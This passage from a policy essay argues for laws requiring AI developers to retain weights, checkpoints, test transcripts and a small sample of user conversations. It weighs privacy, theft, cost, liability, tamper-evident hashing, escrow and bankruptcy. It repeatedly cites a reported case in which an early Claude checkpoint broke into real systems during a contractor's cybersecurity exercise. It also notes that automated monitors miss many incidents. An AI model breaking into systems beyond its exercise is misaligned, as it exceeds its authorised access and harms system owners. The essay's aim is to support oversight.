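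Nobody can pick out the important records in advance. The January transcript looked like one more cybersecurity exercise until someone read it in August. Automated monitors miss too much to solve this problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services which found that people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. If a developer keeps only what its monitors flag, it will delete the records of many failures before anyone complains.

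Voluntary retention can work, which complicates the argument for requiring it. Almost everything researchers have learned from stored transcripts came from organisations that had no legal duty to keep them, and Anthropic published findings that embarrassed it. But a company that deleted its transcripts would have had nothing to publish, so the known cases are little help in estimating how often voluntary retention fails.

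### Objections to a retention duty

Privacy is the most serious objection to keeping conversations. Keeping only a small encrypted sample, deleting it by a fixed date and limiting its use in court would reduce the harm but couldn't rule out a leak. Privacy is a good reason not to keep every conversation. It has little force as an objection to keeping weights or ordinary test transcripts, although weights can contain traces of personal data from training.

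Theft is a greater worry for model weights. Storing them offline and dividing the encryption keys among several holders helps, but depositing a copy with an independent body gives thieves a second place to attack. This added risk strengthens the case for letting developers delete the few most dangerous models.

Industry groups also worry about commercial secrets. In the Washington Examiner article *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice said that the bill's audits and data-sharing requirements "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records". An archive could reduce this risk by keeping a model's weights sealed until its developer retires it, but some risk would remain because an old model may still reveal how its successor works.

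Cost is a weaker objection for large companies. At the storage prices assumed earlier, a company would spend about $300,000 a year to keep ten models of a trillion parameters each, with 30 training checkpoints per model, plus 481 million test transcripts and two years of a 1% sample of ChatGPT-sized traffic. Staff would cost far more. If 20 people cost $400,000 each, the total rises to $8.3 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 1.7% for one that earns $500 million. A threshold that exempts small companies would spare them this expense, but it would also leave their failures unrecorded.

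Lawmakers might also set the rules too early. *Be It Enacted*, an essay on the policy blog Hyperdimensional, argues for a few years of restraint, with mandatory disclosure by developers and ordinary lawsuits to compensate people who are harmed. But those lawsuits are hard to win if the logs and the model are gone. A regulator that requires retention now can later let developers delete unnecessary records, but records deleted while it waits can't be restored.

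That reply doesn't help if the law preserves the wrong thing. A rule that required a copy of the weights at release would miss most of the history of a model that kept learning in use. If models stopped writing out their reasoning, a duty to store that text would preserve very little. Lawmakers could let a regulator update the technical details and make the whole law expire unless they renewed it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a nine-year limit for its own plan. Even with such a limit, a bad rule could waste several years.

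### When logs create liability

The hardest objection to answer is that developers may respond to a retention requirement by recording less. A company that has to keep every transcript for five years might stop recording tool outputs, save summaries instead of full text, or run fewer risky tests.

A minimum logging standard would deal with the first two problems. It could require developers to record everything needed to rerun a test faithfully, along with the model's written reasoning. It would also have to cover tests by contractors, since another company, Irregular, built the exercises in which Claude broke into real systems. But a logging standard wouldn't require developers to run any tests, so regulators would need a separate rule on which tests are mandatory. Even then, a cautious company might avoid optional tests that could produce bad news.

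Limiting what can be used as evidence in court could reduce that caution. Moran's bill would stop anyone from using an incident report, or material created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the developer that submitted it. The bill would also stop governments from using the report to regulate or penalise the developer, except to enforce the reporting law or respond to threats to national security or public safety. People could still sue using information they obtained independently.

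An archive law should distinguish between a report and the evidence behind it. If engineers search old transcripts and write an analysis of what went wrong, the law could keep the analysis out of court but leave the original transcripts available. American courts treat safety repairs similarly: a claimant generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent. Protecting the transcripts too would further reduce the incentive to log less, but it would deny them to the injured people who need them most.

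This compromise would still leave developers some incentive to destroy transcripts, because a transcript might lose them a lawsuit however well the law protected their analysis. Lawmakers could make destruction just as risky by letting courts presume that a missing record the developer was required to keep would have supported the injured person's case, unless the developer could show an innocent reason for the loss. That would discourage deletion once people knew they had been harmed, but it wouldn't help people who never found out.

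A single fine may be too small to make developers keep their archives. In the example above, the archive has an expected legal cost of $10 million a year, so a developer would save money by deleting it and paying a $1 million fine. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine of $1 million per violation per day would exceed that $10 million after ten days. ARI's plan would penalize developers for failing to retain required records, but not for a truthful disclosure alone. Both provisions would suit a retention law, because developers should have more to fear from hiding a failure than from reporting it.

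### Testing the options on three cases

The January 2026 break-in shows how different retention rules would treat records that nobody thought important. Anthropic happened to keep the transcript. A documents-only law would not have required it to, and nobody could have written an incident report before noticing the break-in. An incident trigger would have started in July at the earliest, months after a company with a 30-day limit would have deleted the transcript. A retirement trigger might also have missed the model, because it was an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 that customers never used. A standing duty would have preserved both the transcript and the model, but only if it covered unreleased models, and someone would still have had to search the transcripts to find the break-in.

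Suppose a woman follows a chatbot's advice about a medicine, deletes the chat, and learns from her doctor 13 months later that the advice damaged her liver. An incident trigger would come too late to save her chat. A retirement trigger would save the model, so engineers could run the question she remembers through it a thousand times. A standing duty to keep a 1% sample would have only a 1% chance of preserving her conversation. If the same fault had affected 300 people, there would be about a 95% chance that the sample contained at least one of their conversations. In this case the saved model is much more useful than the sample.

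Old models and interaction logs may not survive a developer's bankruptcy. The people in charge of a bankrupt company generally have to raise money for its creditors, and a buyer may want the newest model but not the old ones. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its customers' genetic data was among the assets for sale. A nonprofit led by the company's co-founder eventually bought the data, but a retention law shouldn't depend on such a buyer appearing.

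| Option | January break-in found in August | Harm noticed after 13 months | Developer goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promise | The transcript survived by Anthropic's choice | The weights may survive, but the chat is probably gone | The promise may end with the company |
| Documents only | No useful record | A description of the model survives, but nobody can test it | Papers may survive |
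| Triggered preservation | Too late for the transcript | The weights survive, but the chat is probably gone | The duty begins when there may be no money to meet it |
| Standing duty | Both transcript and checkpoint survive if the duty covers unreleased models | The weights survive, with a 1% chance for the chat | The material exists, but someone has to take it over |
| Independent deposit | Both survive if the developer deposited them | Same as the standing duty, and outsiders can apply to study the model | Both weights and transcripts survive if the archive can open and run them |

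A regulator that could pass only one rule should choose a retirement trigger, because it would save the model in the second case for very little money and without storing any conversations. The January case also requires a standing duty to keep test transcripts, and bankruptcy requires a copy outside the company. Compulsory samples of conversations add the least in these cases and intrude the most on privacy, so regulators should require them last and keep them small.

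### Who should be covered

| Proposal | Which developers it covers |
|---|---|
| Kill Switch Act | At least $500 million in revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year, and a system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations, over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
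| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | The same computing threshold, over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| ARI | A model trained with at least 10^26 operations, and at least $100 million spent on training in the past year |

Revenue is a poor threshold for a retention duty. A well-funded laboratory that trained a powerful model only for internal use might have almost no revenue. A failing company could also drop below the threshold shortly before bankruptcy, when its archive was most at risk. ARI's combination of computing and spending is a better starting point because it covers models used only internally. Once a model is covered, the duty should last for the whole retention period, even if the developer's size or ownership changes. The FRONTIER Act would require a new disclosure statement by the date a frontier model changes hands, and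 a retention law could require the buyer to accept the duty by the same date.

Businesses that build apps on someone else's model hold many of the logs themselves. Small businesses shouldn't have to keep an archive, but a large hospital chain or bank could keep its own sample on the same terms. Ezell and colleagues suggest strict eligibility rules for zero-retention agreements. Regulators could allow these agreements when a customer has a strong reason for confidentiality and keeps enough of its own records to investigate a failure.

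Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, would have an easier task. They can't sample conversations on other people's computers, and public copies of a popular model will probably survive. They should still keep their training checkpoints and test transcripts, and deposit the original model file, because modified copies circulate under similar names. A company that runs someone else's open model for millions of people should have the same duty to sample conversations as a developer with its own chatbot.

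*Position* (2025) proposes a different requirement, that developers release small "analog" versions of their closed models, on the theory that safety methods that work on the small model also work on the large one. This could help researchers develop better tools, but it wouldn't preserve the particular fault that made a large model give a patient the wrong dose.

### How long to keep each kind of material

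| Material | Suggested minimum | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of every released version and every model in wide internal use, with the software to run them | 10 years after retirement | An outside body reviews the case for keeping them |
| A small set of training checkpoints, including any that developers tested for dangerous abilities | 5 years after training | The developer may delete some after one year if nothing has gone wrong |
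| Test transcripts, including reasoning and tool outputs | 5 years | The developer deletes routine ones and keeps those from unresolved incidents |
| A random 1% of user conversations | 2 years | The developer must delete them unless the user agreed to longer storage or they show an unexplained failure |

These periods are judgements. Ten years for weights roughly matches how long Europe requires technical documents to be kept, so that investigators can check an old description against the model itself. Five years for transcripts is far longer than the seven months in the January case and matches the time the European Commission has to fine a developer. Two years for conversations would cover the case of the woman with liver damage but not a disease that takes a decade to appear. Volunteers could agree to longer storage for research into harms that take longer to appear.

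The retention period for conversations should be a maximum as well as a minimum, because a company could otherwise use the safety law as an excuse to keep them permanently. Developers would also delete a conversation early if the user had a legal right to have it erased, and would delete weights early if an outside body agreed that they were too dangerous to keep. They would record the date and reason for each batch of deletions without keeping the deleted text.

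Someone who thinks a chatbot has harmed them should also be able to ask the developer to keep the conversation. A button could save it for two years and give the user a copy. The developer wouldn't have to guess whether the user consents or which conversations to sample, although this wouldn't help people who noticed the harm after deleting the chat.

### Proving that the records still exist

A regulator could use cryptographic fingerprints, or hashes, to check whether a developer had altered a transcript, just as hashes can be used to identify archived weights. The developer would sign each hash with a private digital key and send it to the regulator. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping records that reveal tampering in this way and limiting who can open them.

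The developer can file a single hash with the regulator to cover all 481 million transcripts. It hashes each transcript, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash remains. To show later that a particular transcript was in the collection, it supplies 29 intermediate hashes, since 2^29 is about 537 million. At 32 bytes each, these total less than a kilobyte. The developer should add a secret random value to each conversation before hashing it, so that nobody can confirm a guess about a short message.

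A hash can't prove that the developer still has the file, so inspectors also need to ask for random records without warning. These checks would catch large-scale deletion but almost certainly miss the removal of a few damaging records. If a developer had secretly deleted 1% of its transcripts, an inspector who requested 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If it had deleted only the seven transcripts with break-ins, the chance would be about 1 in 229,000.

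A hash also can't show that a transcript is false, or that the developer left one out before filing. The computers that run the tests could number every run automatically and send the numbers to the archive the same day, so that a missing run would leave a visible gap. Inspectors could also compare the list of runs with records of chip use, since a 30-hour test shows up in the computing bill. A determined company could falsify these records too, but more employees would have to take part, and any of them could report it.

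To verify stored weights, an inspector should check the hash and then run the model. The archive could keep a few hundred test questions with the model's original answers, or with the range of its answers if it chooses words randomly. Once a year, the archive's staff would ask the stored model the same questions and compare the answers.

### Custody, bankruptcy and funding

An independent archive could use escrow, as software customers already do. In software escrow, a third party holds a copy of a program's source code and hands it over under conditions set in the contract, such as the supplier's bankruptcy. An AI developer would deposit the encrypted weights and the accompanying software when it releases a model. Independent keyholders would agree to decrypt the weights only if the model was retired, a serious incident occurred or the developer went bankrupt. If the developer held the only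 key, an unpaid employee could leave with it.

The law would have to let creditors sell the developer's copy but not recall the archive's. A buyer could keep the exclusive right to sell the model, while the archive used its copy only for research. Conversations need a different arrangement. The developer could hold the encrypted text while the archive held the keys. After a bankruptcy, the archive could either take over the text or destroy the keys.

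Legal deposit, which requires publishers to give copies of their books to national libraries, is a precedent for requiring AI developers to deposit model weights in an archive. In the United States, however, a federal appeals court ruled in *Valancourt Books v. Garland* in 2023 that the government couldn't demand free physical copies of a small publisher's books, because this took private property without compensation. AI companies would probably make a similar argument about their weights, which are far more valuable. Requiring a digital copy that the archive couldn't use commercially might be easier to defend, but lawmakers should expect a lawsuit. Even if courts struck down a deposit requirement, they might uphold a requirement that developers keep their own weights.

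Developers should pay for storage in advance, so that the archive has the money even if the company later fails. Storing a trillion-parameter model and its 30 checkpoints for ten years would cost about $150,000 per copy at today's assumed price. A developer could pay that at release, and it would be a tiny fraction of the cost of training.

The archive itself would need a continuing levy on developers. Suppose it held two copies of 100 models and of five developers' test transcripts, employed 60 people at $250,000 each, and rented enough chips to run one old model at a time. It would cost about $20 million a year, mostly for staff. If five developers shared that equally, each would pay $4 million. ARI proposes a similar arrangement for examination fees, which developers would pay into a fund that the regulator administers. Such a fund would give the regulator some power over the archive's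 budget, but fixing the levy by law for several years would limit that power.

### When governments disagree

Governments could share one archive for weights, but they might not want to. A European regulator may doubt that an American archive would give it access to a model during a trade dispute, and an American security agency may object to sending a powerful model abroad. A second archive would solve the first problem but create another target for thieves. A safer compromise is to keep the weights in one country and give foreign regulators some of the keys and a treaty right to submit experiments. The host government could still block access to machines on its territory despite the treaty.

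The law where a user lives should govern how their conversations are kept. If an American retention rule excluded European users to avoid conflicting with their right to erasure, researchers would need separate samples from Europe to learn whether a fault was more common in German. China and other countries may refuse to let their citizens' conversations leave the country, so an international archive would probably have to share counts and newly written test prompts instead of the conversations themselves.

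American states face a similar conflict with the federal government. The FRONTIER Act would stop them from imposing new requirements on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits or incident reports. A state retention law might fall under that ban, but the bill is unclear. ARI would let states set stricter rules than the federal ones.

If Congress does nothing, the states will have the better chance of requiring retention. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers developments through June 2026, found that the strictest state AI bills had failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice had become law. A state could begin by requiring every large developer to preserve the weights of its released models, as Anthropic has already promised to do. It could enforce that requirement against any company that sold to its residents. A foreign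 developer that only published its weights for free would be much harder to reach, but anyone, including the state, could keep a copy of those weights.
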